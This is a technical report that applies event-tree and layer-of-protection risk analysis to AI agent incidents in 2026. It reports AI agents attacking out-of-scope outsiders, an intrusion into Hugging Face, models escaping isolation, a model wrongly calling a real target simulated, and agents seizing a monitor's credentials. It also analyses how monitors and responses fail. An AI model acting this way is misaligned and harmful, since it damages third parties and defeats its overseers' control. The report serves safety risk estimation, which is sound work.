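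"Completed" is a little misleading here because the paper's last stage is an attempt to deliver harmful code to an outside project, including attempts that the project's maintainer blocked. The 29.2% is therefore an e, and the tree still needs a q for the maintainer. The increase from July's 8% doesn't show that models became worse, because in July any unsanctioned action counted and the models and tasks were different.

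In the cyber ranges, AISI tells the model to attack the simulated network, so the results measure how likely an attack is to succeed if the model attempts it, not whether a model would attack unasked. In April 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports 6 of 10 in May for a later version, but labels its figures unconfirmed. The 95% intervals for the two success rates are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so ten runs each are too few to establish that the later version was better.

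A tree for unsanctioned attacks needs both readiness and skill. The skill factor should come from runs in which the same model had already gone out of scope. Multiplying 0.292 by 0.6 would instead combine one developer's readiness figure with another's skill figure. It would also require assuming that a model succeeds as often against a target it picked for itself as against one that AISI built for it.

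### From the test to everyday use

AISI had reasons for its test conditions, but those conditions make e differ from its value in everyday use, and some of them lower it.

If e is measured with the classifiers off, the unadjusted figure is too high for a released product. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the aim was to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. An escalation branch needs this measurement if the tree has a separate q for the classifiers. Measuring e with the classifiers on and then multiplying by their q would count their effect twice.

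The lack of defenders also makes e too high. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that The Last Ones had no active defences. Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December 2026, had automated protection but no security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which would make e too low for those targets. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI adds that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve on its results.

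Recognising a test can bias e either way. If a model suspects a test in a share r of the runs, then

measured e = r × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose r is 0.5 and the model attacks in 10% of the runs in which it suspects nothing. If it never attacks when it suspects a test, the measured e is 5%, half what it should be. If it attacks in 30% of the runs in which it suspects a test, because it thinks nobody can get hurt, the measured e is 20%, twice what it should be. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of the first pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, whose awareness that AISI might be testing its alignment generally led it not to attack. Souly and colleagues think the second pattern may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks.

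The July incident makes the second pattern less reassuring. Mythos 5 was on the real internet and still claimed that the real person it was targeting was simulated, for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues judge invalid. If models can make this mistake outside a simulation, a high rate of attacks in runs where they think nothing is real is still relevant to everyday use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such attacks as important evidence even when the model has said that its environment is simulated.

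Choosing tasks because they provoke the behaviour makes e too high, possibly by a large factor. The instructions for generating AISI's September scenarios described which kinds of situation were likely to elicit unsanctioned attacks. In the ten scenarios that had elicited them most often in early testing, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 runs, less than a sixth of the earlier rate.

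The best remedy is to include the provocation in the initiating event. Suppose a service handles a million agent sessions a year, and in 0.1% of them an agent with internet access faces a task it cannot solve by permitted means. If the initiating event is such a session, f is 1,000 a year, and an e of 0.29 gives 290 attempted attacks a year before any safeguard acts. Applying the same e to all sessions would give 290,000. The analyst then has to count the sessions with such a task, which is difficult, but e is at least applied only to the kind of session it describes.

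Time limits, however, bias the estimate downward. Souly and colleagues note that models sometimes ran out of budget at an earlier stage, so 29.2% is a lower bound for longer runs of the same scenarios. The upward biases probably outweigh the downward ones for an ordinary session, but this is much less certain for an agent that works for days on a task it cannot solve.

### When the model changes

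A probability measured on one model can be out of date within months. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a simulation with no deliberately planted route to compromise, in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The 95% intervals for the two newer models' success rates start at 74% and 72%, respectively.

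A tree built on GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a probability of zero at this branch, so F would have been zero for every sequence through it. Using the upper limit of a statistical interval would have been more careful, but the estimate would still have been too low. Ten failures in ten runs, for instance, would give an interval that reaches only 31%, far below the next model's success rate. The interval accounts for chance variation in one model's runs, but not for the difference between that model and its successor.

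The near-certain success is partly due to the range, where a setup mistake placed the two newer models further inside the network than AISI had intended. On a separate set of hacking challenges, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the three lower levels of difficulty, but neither solved a challenge at the highest level. An analyst who changed e from 0 to 1 for all targets would therefore overcorrect.

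When the probabilities of several branches change, the effects multiply. If a new model raises e₁, the chance of starting an unsanctioned attack, from 0.06 to 0.29 and e₂, the chance of succeeding, from 0.1 to 0.7, their product rises from 0.006 to 0.203. With f and the q's unchanged, last year's tree would underestimate F by a factor of 34. In a tree for deliberate misuse, f may rise too, because the median cost of a successful Zero Energy run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and attempts are likely to become more common as they get cheaper.

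Even the direction in which readiness changes between models is uncertain. AISI found GPT-6 Astra more willing than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack outsiders. But OpenAI tested both models in realistic browsing and office settings and found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. Anthropic's newest models also misused resources far less often than Mythos 5 in the company's Siren test. Scaling up every e by a general trend in AI capability would therefore be a mistake. The probabilities on the skill branches have mostly risen with new models, but those on the readiness branches need to be measured again for each version, in situations close to the one that starts the tree.

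## Estimating the chance that safeguards interrupt the sequence

Each q in an event tree is a safeguard's probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any occasion when the safeguard needs to work. A spreading fire is a demand on a sprinkler, and a model starting to attack an outside computer is a demand on a monitoring system.

### Detecting, deciding and acting

Most safeguards for AI agents depend on people at some point. A monitor or a person has to detect the problem, somebody has to decide to intervene, and the intervention has to work, all before the harm occurs. If any of these steps fails, so does the interruption:

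q = 1 − p(detect) × p(decide) × p(act)

Suppose a monitor detects 80% of intrusions in time, staff decide to stop the model in 70% of those cases, and the shutdown then works in 90%. The chance that the safeguards interrupt an intrusion is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, so q, the chance that they fail, is about 0.5. An analyst who considered only the monitor's detection rate would put q at 0.2 and underestimate F by a factor of about 2.5.

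The breakdown also shows where an improvement would help most. A perfect monitor would lower q from 0.5 to 0.37, but staff who always decided to stop the model would lower it to 0.28. For q to fall to 0.1, three equally reliable steps would each have to succeed 96.5% of the time.

A late alert leaves less time to decide and act, so the chance that each step succeeds depends on how much time the earlier steps took. If one team measures what share of intrusions a monitor finds within a day, and another measures how often staff can shut down a model when the alert arrives immediately, multiplying the two results does not give the chance of stopping an intrusion, because staff may have much less time to act when the alert is late.

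### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies often use a simplified event tree called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out the method in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). The analyst takes one initiating event and one harmful outcome, and multiplies the frequency of the event by the failure probability of each protective layer between them:

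F = f × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

This is the event-tree formula for the path on which every layer fails. If the harm also requires a further condition, such as a spark that ignites a leak, the analyst multiplies by the probability of that condition, which is one of the e terms.

A chemical reactor's cooling might fail once in ten years. If an operator who hears an alarm fails to correct the problem with probability 0.1, and an automatic shutdown and a pressure relief valve each fail with probability 0.01, the vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 times a year, or once in a million years. Analysts usually round the inputs to powers of ten and expect no more precision from the result.

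The small result depends on strict rules about what counts as a layer. A layer must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. If the alarm relies on the sensor whose fault stopped the cooling, it won't sound, so the analyst removes it from the calculation and F becomes ten times higher. A layer must also be effective, which means it can prevent the outcome by itself in the time available. An alarm and the operator who answers it therefore count as one layer. A layer must be auditable, so that someone can confirm from tests and records that it still achieves the claimed q. By convention, it must also cut the frequency at least tenfold, so the safeguard with a q of 0.5 would not count.

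Few AI safeguards would clearly meet the requirements of layer of protection analysis (LOPA). A model's own restraint is not independent when the initiating event is the model going beyond its task, because one flaw in its training could cause both the event and the failure of restraint. When a model stops by itself, as one did in Anthropic's tests, an event tree can include that as an interruption, but it would not count as a safeguard in a strict LOPA. A person on call could qualify, but only if they have enough time to respond and the company keeps records of alerts and responses. Safeguards that tend to fail together need a different calculation.

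### Typical values for equipment and people

The values below are the usual ones in LOPA, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the international standard IEC 61511.

| Safeguard | Typical q | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process control | 0.1 | A cap set by convention |
| Pressure relief valve | 0.01 | Plant experience, with a wide published range |
| Automatic safety shutdown, lowest grade | 0.01 to 0.1 | Component failure rates and test intervals |
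| Automatic safety shutdown, third grade | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Component failure rates and test intervals |
| Person with 10 minutes to respond | 0.1 to 1 | Mostly judgement |
| Person with 40 minutes to respond | 0.01 to 0.1 | Mostly judgement |

The values for people assume a clear signal and a simple, well-documented action.

Equipment values rest on a large number of similar devices and on regular testing. A valve that has silently seized stays seized until the next test. If such faults arise at a rate of λ per year and the plant tests every T years, a fault that arises between tests lasts for half the interval on average, so

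q ≈ λT / 2.

With λ = 0.02, q is 0.01 if the valve is tested yearly and about 0.05 if it is tested every five years, so q depends on the test schedule as well as the valve. This estimate carries over poorly to the classifiers that block dangerous requests to an AI model, because they fail on particular inputs rather than at random, and an attacker or a persistent agent can search for those inputs.

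Estimates of human error have a weaker basis. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the NRC, puts the probability that a control-room crew fails to diagnose a single abnormal event at 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30. These figures rest largely on expert judgement, and the handbook gives each an uncertainty of a factor of ten. For a cautious first pass, it offers 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 instead, which are five to ten times as high.

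Another method, Williams's HEART (1986), starts with an error probability for the type of task and adjusts it for conditions. A routine, highly practised task starts at 0.02. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If an analyst judges the shortage to be half as bad as it could be, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, which gives 0.12. A totally unfamiliar task, performed at speed with no real idea of the consequences, starts at 0.55.

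Neither source covers people who supervise AI agents. Responding to an alert about agent behaviour that nobody has seen before is closer to HEART's unfamiliar task than to the work of a trained crew with a procedure for every alarm. A q between 0.1 and 0.5 would be a more defensible starting point than 0.001, even if the person has half an hour to respond.

### Interruption as a race

Instead of estimating whether each step happens in time, an analyst can compare two durations: how long the sequence takes to reach the harm, and how long the defenders take to stop it. The simplest version assumes that both follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing in the next minute is always the same. Call the mean escalation time E and the mean response time R. The probability that the harm has not yet occurred at time t is exp(−t/E), and the probability density of a response at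 that moment is exp(−t/R)/R. Multiplying the two and adding up over all t gives

chance of stopping in time = E / (E + R),

so q = R / (E + R). Only the ratio of the two means matters.

| Mean escalation time | Mean response time | Chance of stopping in time | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 hours | 25% | 0.75 |
| 30 minutes | 6 hours | 8% | 0.92 |
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 92% | 0.08 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 75% | 0.25 |

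Faster escalation raises F by a larger proportion when safeguards are fast. If escalation speeds up from two hours to 30 minutes, a team that takes six hours to respond goes from failing most of the time to failing almost always, and F rises by only 23%. For a team that takes ten minutes, q more than triples, and so does F. To keep a 90% chance of success, defenders must be nine times as fast as the escalation, which means responding in about 13 minutes when escalation takes two hours and in just over three minutes when it takes 30 minutes.

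The exponential assumption overstates how often slow defenders succeed. With a mean response time of six hours, it implies that 15% of responses take less than an hour, and those account for much of the 25% success rate. If the response always took exactly six hours, the chance of stopping an escalation that takes two hours on average would be exp(−6/2), or 5%. An analyst who has data on actual response times should use their spread as well as their mean.

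The race also assumes that a response comes eventually. If nobody ever notices 20% of incidents, the chance of success in the first row falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. The response time runs from the start of the sequence and includes detecting, deciding and acting, so multiplying by separate probabilities of doing each in time would count those steps twice.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented race of 2026 between AI agents and safeguards is the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but exchanged messages during a hacking test. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

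Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the preparations on other companies' systems. According to OpenAI, the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 UTC on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours later. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that the last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

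Escalation thus took less than 13 hours, and the response took about 46. If these were the means of the two distributions, the race model would give at most a 22% chance of stopping such an intrusion in time. One case cannot establish a mean, but it shows that the response needed to be several times faster to have a good chance of success.

During those 46 hours, several of Hugging Face's security tools gave signals, noze reports, but the alerts stayed at too low a severity and nobody connected them while the attack was spreading. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the eventual discovery to a system that uses language models to sort security signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

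OpenAI had several chances to interrupt the sequence earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The table combines OpenAI's alerts with Hugging Face's response.

| Date | Detection | Decision and action | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the run need not stop | The agents kept their unauthorised access for another week |
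| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a service the agents had overloaded | OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed tests on 7 July | Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face connected its security signals | Its team cut off the agents' access | OpenAI's tests, with no link yet made to the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 | Agents gained control of an OpenAI machine at 15:59 |

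The failures occurred at different steps. On 27 June detection worked but the decision failed, two weeks before the intrusion. On 5 July all three steps worked, but the fix held for no more than about a day once tests resumed, so an analyst would need to specify how long a sequence must stay stopped before the safeguard counts as successful. On 19 July the response took five and a half hours from the alert, while the agents needed just under four hours to gain control of the machine.

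All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the intrusion at Hugging Face also began on a weekend. Response times measured during office hours would probably make q look better than it is.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible. It made this public the next day. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week before OpenAI made the connection.

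By then, some of the harm had already been done. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's finding that they had accessed five customer datasets connected to the hacking test. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, but the agents may never have tried to alter them. METR judges that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so Hugging Face's response shouldn't be credited with preventing tampering.

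An agent's activity can end without a safeguard stopping it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. If they reached a limit on length, the tree needs a branch for runs that end by themselves, and the probability of that branch would change whenever OpenAI allowed longer runs.

Carrying out the decision to stop also took longer than switching off one test. OpenAI had blocked new launches of the test by 20 July and reported the whole family of internal models shut down by 23 July. But it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

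### The Medicare portal

A second case is an incident on 18 June involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August, six to eleven weeks later, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

These dates measure how long it took to inform the party that could protect the portal. An analyst cannot use them to estimate q for the portal's own defences, because they do not show when the activity stopped or what stopped it. Notification was too slow to guard against fast harm. With a mean response time of 84 days and a mean escalation time of 13 hours, the race model gives a 0.6% chance of stopping the sequence in time. The analyst should set q to 1 for that kind of notification, unless the harm takes weeks to develop, as it might when criminals slowly exploit stolen records.

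### Why data on demands are scarce

In principle, q is the number of times a safeguard failed divided by the number of times it was needed. Both numbers are hard to obtain for AI safeguards.

Successes tend to go unrecorded because nothing happens afterwards. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days, but nobody followed them up because security systems often file blocked attempts as routine information. A company that remembers three failures but has no record of 297 successes would estimate q as 1 when the true figure is 0.01.

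Counting every blocked attempt creates the opposite error. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The safeguards' failure rate per action was therefore low, yet the intrusion succeeded. If a safeguard lets through one attempt in 1,000 and an agent makes 5,000 independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is 99.3%. When f counts intrusions, q should be the probability that an intrusion gets past the safeguard, however many attempts it involves.

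Failures of detection are missing from the data for a different reason. When a victim never notices an intrusion, as in Anthropic's tests, it has no record of the failure. A detection rate based only on known incidents will therefore be too high. A second search by a different method can help correct it. Suppose a monitor flagged 20 incidents, a later review of the logs found 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The monitor caught half of the incidents that the review found, which suggests a true total of about 20 / 0.5 = 40. If both methods miss the same well-hidden incidents, however, the true total is higher and the monitor caught less than half of them.

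Public cases are also a biased sample. Every row in the Hugging Face table describes a step that was not interrupted, but we know these details because the intrusion happened. If an alert had led someone to stop a run in June, it would probably never have appeared in a public report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and it wants developers to track such incidents systematically. Tracking them would provide more failures to study, but estimating q also requires the cases in which a safeguard worked.

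Drills can fill part of the gap, but they are easier than real incidents. Participants usually know that something is about to happen, the alert is clear, and stopping the exercise disrupts nothing. In a real incident, staff have to interrupt expensive work in response to an ambiguous signal that may be a false alarm. Passing a drill is therefore weak evidence that q is low, whereas failing one is fairly strong evidence that it is high. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, recalls that the institute's two exercises in 2025 simulated a loss of control at an AI developer and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. A company would also need about 29 realistic drills without a failure to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that q is below 0.1. For 0.01 it would need about 300, which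 would take 25 years at one a month.

Replaying old incidents has a similar limitation. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, leaving ample time for a response that takes five and a half hours. But OpenAI improved its detection methods with hindsight about this incident. The replay also tests only detection, not whether staff would act on the alert. In June, staff let the run continue even though the alert came two weeks early.

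The 2026 cases also provide little evidence about continuous monitoring of agents, because IST finds that none of the incidents it examined had any. OpenAI did have security alerts on its network, so IST's finding seems to refer to monitoring of the agents' own actions. A q estimated from these cases would be too pessimistic for a company that watches its agents as they work and can halt them automatically. It may be too optimistic for an ordinary victim, since IST points out that Hugging Face is an AI company with AI-based defences, which may have made the intrusion easier to detect.

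### Gaps in emergency response

When ordinary safeguards fail, an emergency response is the last event in the tree that can interrupt the sequence. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found gaps at each step of such a response. Loss of control here means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, with possibly catastrophic results.

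For detection, Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs and little independent checking of developers' own monitoring. For decisions, they found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. This may be the most serious gap for estimating q, because without a threshold the probability depends on who is on call. On 27 June, for example, staff knew that agents in a test were doing something unexpected, but had to judge for themselves whether it was bad enough to stop.

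OpenAI has since introduced something closer to a threshold. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing concerning activity. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that would stop a test when nobody responds. These rules make stopping the default, which should raise p(decide) considerably. If the whole response took one hour on average, the race model would give a 67% chance of stopping a two-hour escalation, compared with 25% for a six-hour response. For a 30-minute escalation, the chance would be only 33%. The 30-minute notification time is a goal, and it is counted from when the monitor surfaces the activity, so any earlier delay would lengthen the response.

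Containment becomes harder with time. Somani and colleagues warn that it may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. In that case, late detection lowers p(act) even when there is still time before the harm. On 19 July, while OpenAI's responders were still investigating, the agents obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. There is no sign that they used the credentials to disable the tool, but a tree that assigned the shutdown a fixed probability of success would not account for this possibility.

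The response can also depend on tools that fail under emergency conditions. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Preparing such a model in advance would shorten R, the mean response time, even without better detection.

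*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rates loss-of-control scenarios on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. The distinction is useful for a tree because two sequences with equally severe outcomes can need very different values of q. But the persistence scores are not probabilities, and the paper does not estimate how likely each scenario is. Stix and colleagues call for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, and Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises to test such plans. If companies recorded the time of detection, decision and shutdown in those exercises and in every real alert, analysts could start to replace assumed response times with measured ones.

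## Multiplying the branches when they are not independent

Multiplying f, the e's and the q's gives the right F only if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Analysts often lack data for conditional probabilities and use overall averages instead, but doing so assumes the steps are independent. For AI incidents, that assumption will usually make F too low, because whatever makes one step go wrong tends to make the next one go wrong too.

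### A tree built from Anthropic's review

The three incidents that Anthropic counted in July are enough to fill in a small event tree. The tree starts with an intrusion into a real organisation. The sequence could then end early if the model stops itself or the target notices.

The initiating frequency f is 3 in 141,006 runs. The model failed to stop itself in two of the three incidents, so q₁ = 2/3. In its July post, Anthropic wrote that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, although it also wrote that it had not yet managed to reach one of them. Taking the statement at face value, the target noticed nothing in either of the two incidents that got this far, so q₂ = 2/2. Then

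F = (3 / 141,006) × (2/3) × (2/2) = 2 / 141,006,

or about 1.4 per 100,000 runs.

| End state | Incidents | Rate per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops itself | 1 | 0.7 |
| The model continues and the target notices | 0 | 0 |
| The model continues and the target does not notice | 2 | 1.4 |
| All intrusions | 3 | 2.1 |

An analyst could have counted the incidents in which the model continued and nobody noticed, without using the tree. There were two, so the estimated frequency is again 2/141,006. The agreement doesn't confirm anything, because the 3 and one of the 2s cancel out of the product. Whenever all the branch estimates come from the same set of cases, their product must equal the frequency from a direct count.

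The tree also makes the data look less informative. The 95% interval runs from 9% to 99% for q₁ and from 16% to 100% for q₂, so neither probability is well constrained by itself. The direct count of two gives an interval of 0.17 to 5.1 per 100,000, which is wide but usable.

Splitting the path into branches helps when there is separate evidence about one of them, because a direct count can't use that evidence. In its September assessment, Anthropic re-ran the research model that had stopped itself, starting from points within the original session. The model went on attacking in most of the new attempts, so Anthropic thinks the stop may have been luck. Suppose the model continues 70% of the time. If the other two models always continue, the average q₁ is (1 + 1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.9 instead of 0.67, and F rises to 1.9 per 100,000. The other two models might sometimes have stopped, which would lower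 the estimate, and re-running them could show how often.

Separate branches also help with models that have no incidents to count. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took similar actions roughly 30% of the time. An analyst could get a first estimate of the attack branch for these newer models by multiplying the probability measured on Mythos 5 by 30/80. This assumes that the ratio would be the same on the real internet. Anthropic is cautious about that because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

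Other branches add only assumptions. In the fourth incident, the model had tried to quit and could not. An analyst who codes this as "the model does not stop itself" gets a q₁ of 3/4, and one who counts the attempt as stopping gets 2/4. Neither is quite right, since the model tried to quit before the intrusion and the branch covers only whether it stops afterwards. A better tree would have separate branches for whether the model tries to stop and whether its environment allows it to, but four incidents are too few to estimate both probabilities.

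The last branch, whether the target noticed, is harder to estimate. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that Anthropic had notified the parties affected by the fourth incident but disclosed no more details, so it is unclear whether the target had noticed anything. Applying the earlier 2/2 to this incident would be a guess.

The tree also omits an actual interruption, the software registry's removal of Mythos 5's harmful package. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security vendors scanning new packages for malware. If so, the package reached the companies most likely to notice it, and a q₂ based on them may be too low for ordinary victims.

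### How the uncertainty grows

Analysts often describe an uncertain factor with a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be above k times the median as below 1/k times the median. The error factor (EF) is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. If the median is 0.001 and the error factor is 10, the 90% range is 0.0001 to 0.01.

When independent lognormal factors are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add, so

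ln EF(product) = √[(ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)² + … + (ln EFₙ)²].

If n factors each have an error factor of 10, their product has an error factor of 10 to the power √n when the errors are independent, and 10 to the power n when they all go in the same direction.

| Number of factors | Error factor, independent errors | Error factor, errors that move together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 26 | 100 |
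| 3 | 54 | 1,000 |
| 5 | about 170 | 100,000 |

Suppose five such factors give a median F of once in 10,000 years. With independent errors, the 90% range runs from about once in 1.7 million years to once in 58 years. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair of factors raises the error factor from about 170 to about 7,500.

Multiplying the factors also widens the gap between the mean and the median. Each factor's mean is 2.66 times its median, but the mean of the product of five factors is 134 times its median. The expected frequency in the example is therefore about once in 75 years, although the median is once in 10,000 years. An operator who compares the median with a safety target could conclude that the plant or AI service is far safer than it is on average.

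These figures overstate the upper end when the probabilities are large. A q with a median of 0.3 and an error factor of 10 would have a 95th percentile of 3, which is impossible. A beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, suits such branches better.

The least certain factor contributes most to the uncertainty of the product. If one factor has an error factor of 10 and four others have error factors of 2, the product has an error factor of about 15. Reducing the 10 to 3 would cut that to about 6, whereas perfect knowledge of the other four would only cut it to 10. In many AI trees the least certain factor will be f, because exposure is so hard to measure, and more laboratory tests of the e's won't help much with that.

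### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

Multiplying the branch probabilities can give the wrong answer even when the analyst knows every q exactly, because the safeguards may fail on the same occasions. Two alarms on one power supply can each have a well-measured q of 0.01 and still fail together when the power goes out. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them, and that the rest are independent. For n safeguards with the same q,

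probability that all fail ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ.

With three safeguards, q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011. If they failed independently, it would be 0.1³ = 0.001. So joint failure is about 11 times as likely when a tenth of the failures are shared.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
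| 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

Adding safeguards cannot bring the probability below the first term. A fourth safeguard with the same β would reduce the probability only from 0.0107 to 0.0101, while halving β for the existing three would reduce it to 0.006.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause that disables all ten (β = 0.1), the probability would be 0.01, a hundred million times the independent figure.

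Dung and Mai examine seven techniques for making models behave as intended and ask under which of seven general conditions each might fail. One condition is that developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance that safety requires, and another is a sudden jump in capabilities. They tentatively conclude that the techniques might fail under many of the same conditions, though with notable differences. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how often techniques fail together, so it can't supply a value for β, but it does support assuming that β is well above zero.

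They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails on different occasions to one that fails less often. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a safeguard with a q of 0.1 gets a partner that is just as good, but half of each one's failures come from a shared cause and the rest are independent. The pair then fails with probability 0.0525. With a much weaker partner that has a q of 0.3 but fails independently, the probability is only 0.03.

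### Where dependence comes from in AI

The same capability often affects the chance of success at several steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection, yet most current risk models assume independent parameters, usually without justification. Suppose half of attempted attacks use a strong model and pass each step with probability 0.8, while the other half use a weak model and pass each step with probability 0.2. The average probability of passing a step is 0.5, so an analyst who assumes independence would expect about 3% of attacks to pass five steps. The true share is about 16%, almost all of it from attacks that use the strong model.

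Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake. In all four of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. A second copy used to approve the first one's actions would therefore add less protection than its error rate suggests. The decisions of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack were also not independent.

Monitors can share the weaknesses of the models they watch. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the three July incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. A separate classifier for dangerous autonomous actions would also have blocked two of the three. If the two safeguards were independent, both would miss an incident with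 probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%. The probability is 33% if they miss the same incident and zero if they miss different ones. Knowing how often each safeguard fails separately is not enough to tell which of these is right. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, so at least one layer did not share this weakness.

In that case one flaw, the biased reasoning, affected three factors in the tree. It made the model more willing to attack (an e), less likely to stop itself (a q) and harder for one monitor to catch (another q).

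Whether a model stops also depends on what it has already done. When Anthropic added a reminder about which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had received. If it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The reminder's q therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.6 over those turns, and an analyst who measured q only right after the reminder would underestimate F by a factor of six.

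An agent or attacker that can choose its route will favour the weakest one. Suppose three routes into a network have defences that fail with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3. An attacker who picks a route at random succeeds 12% of the time, one who knows the weakest route succeeds 30% of the time, and one who tries all three succeeds 34% of the time. Choosing among targets has the same effect. Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it compromised one, so the average company's q would not predict whether such a search succeeds.

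### A bow-tie for loss of control

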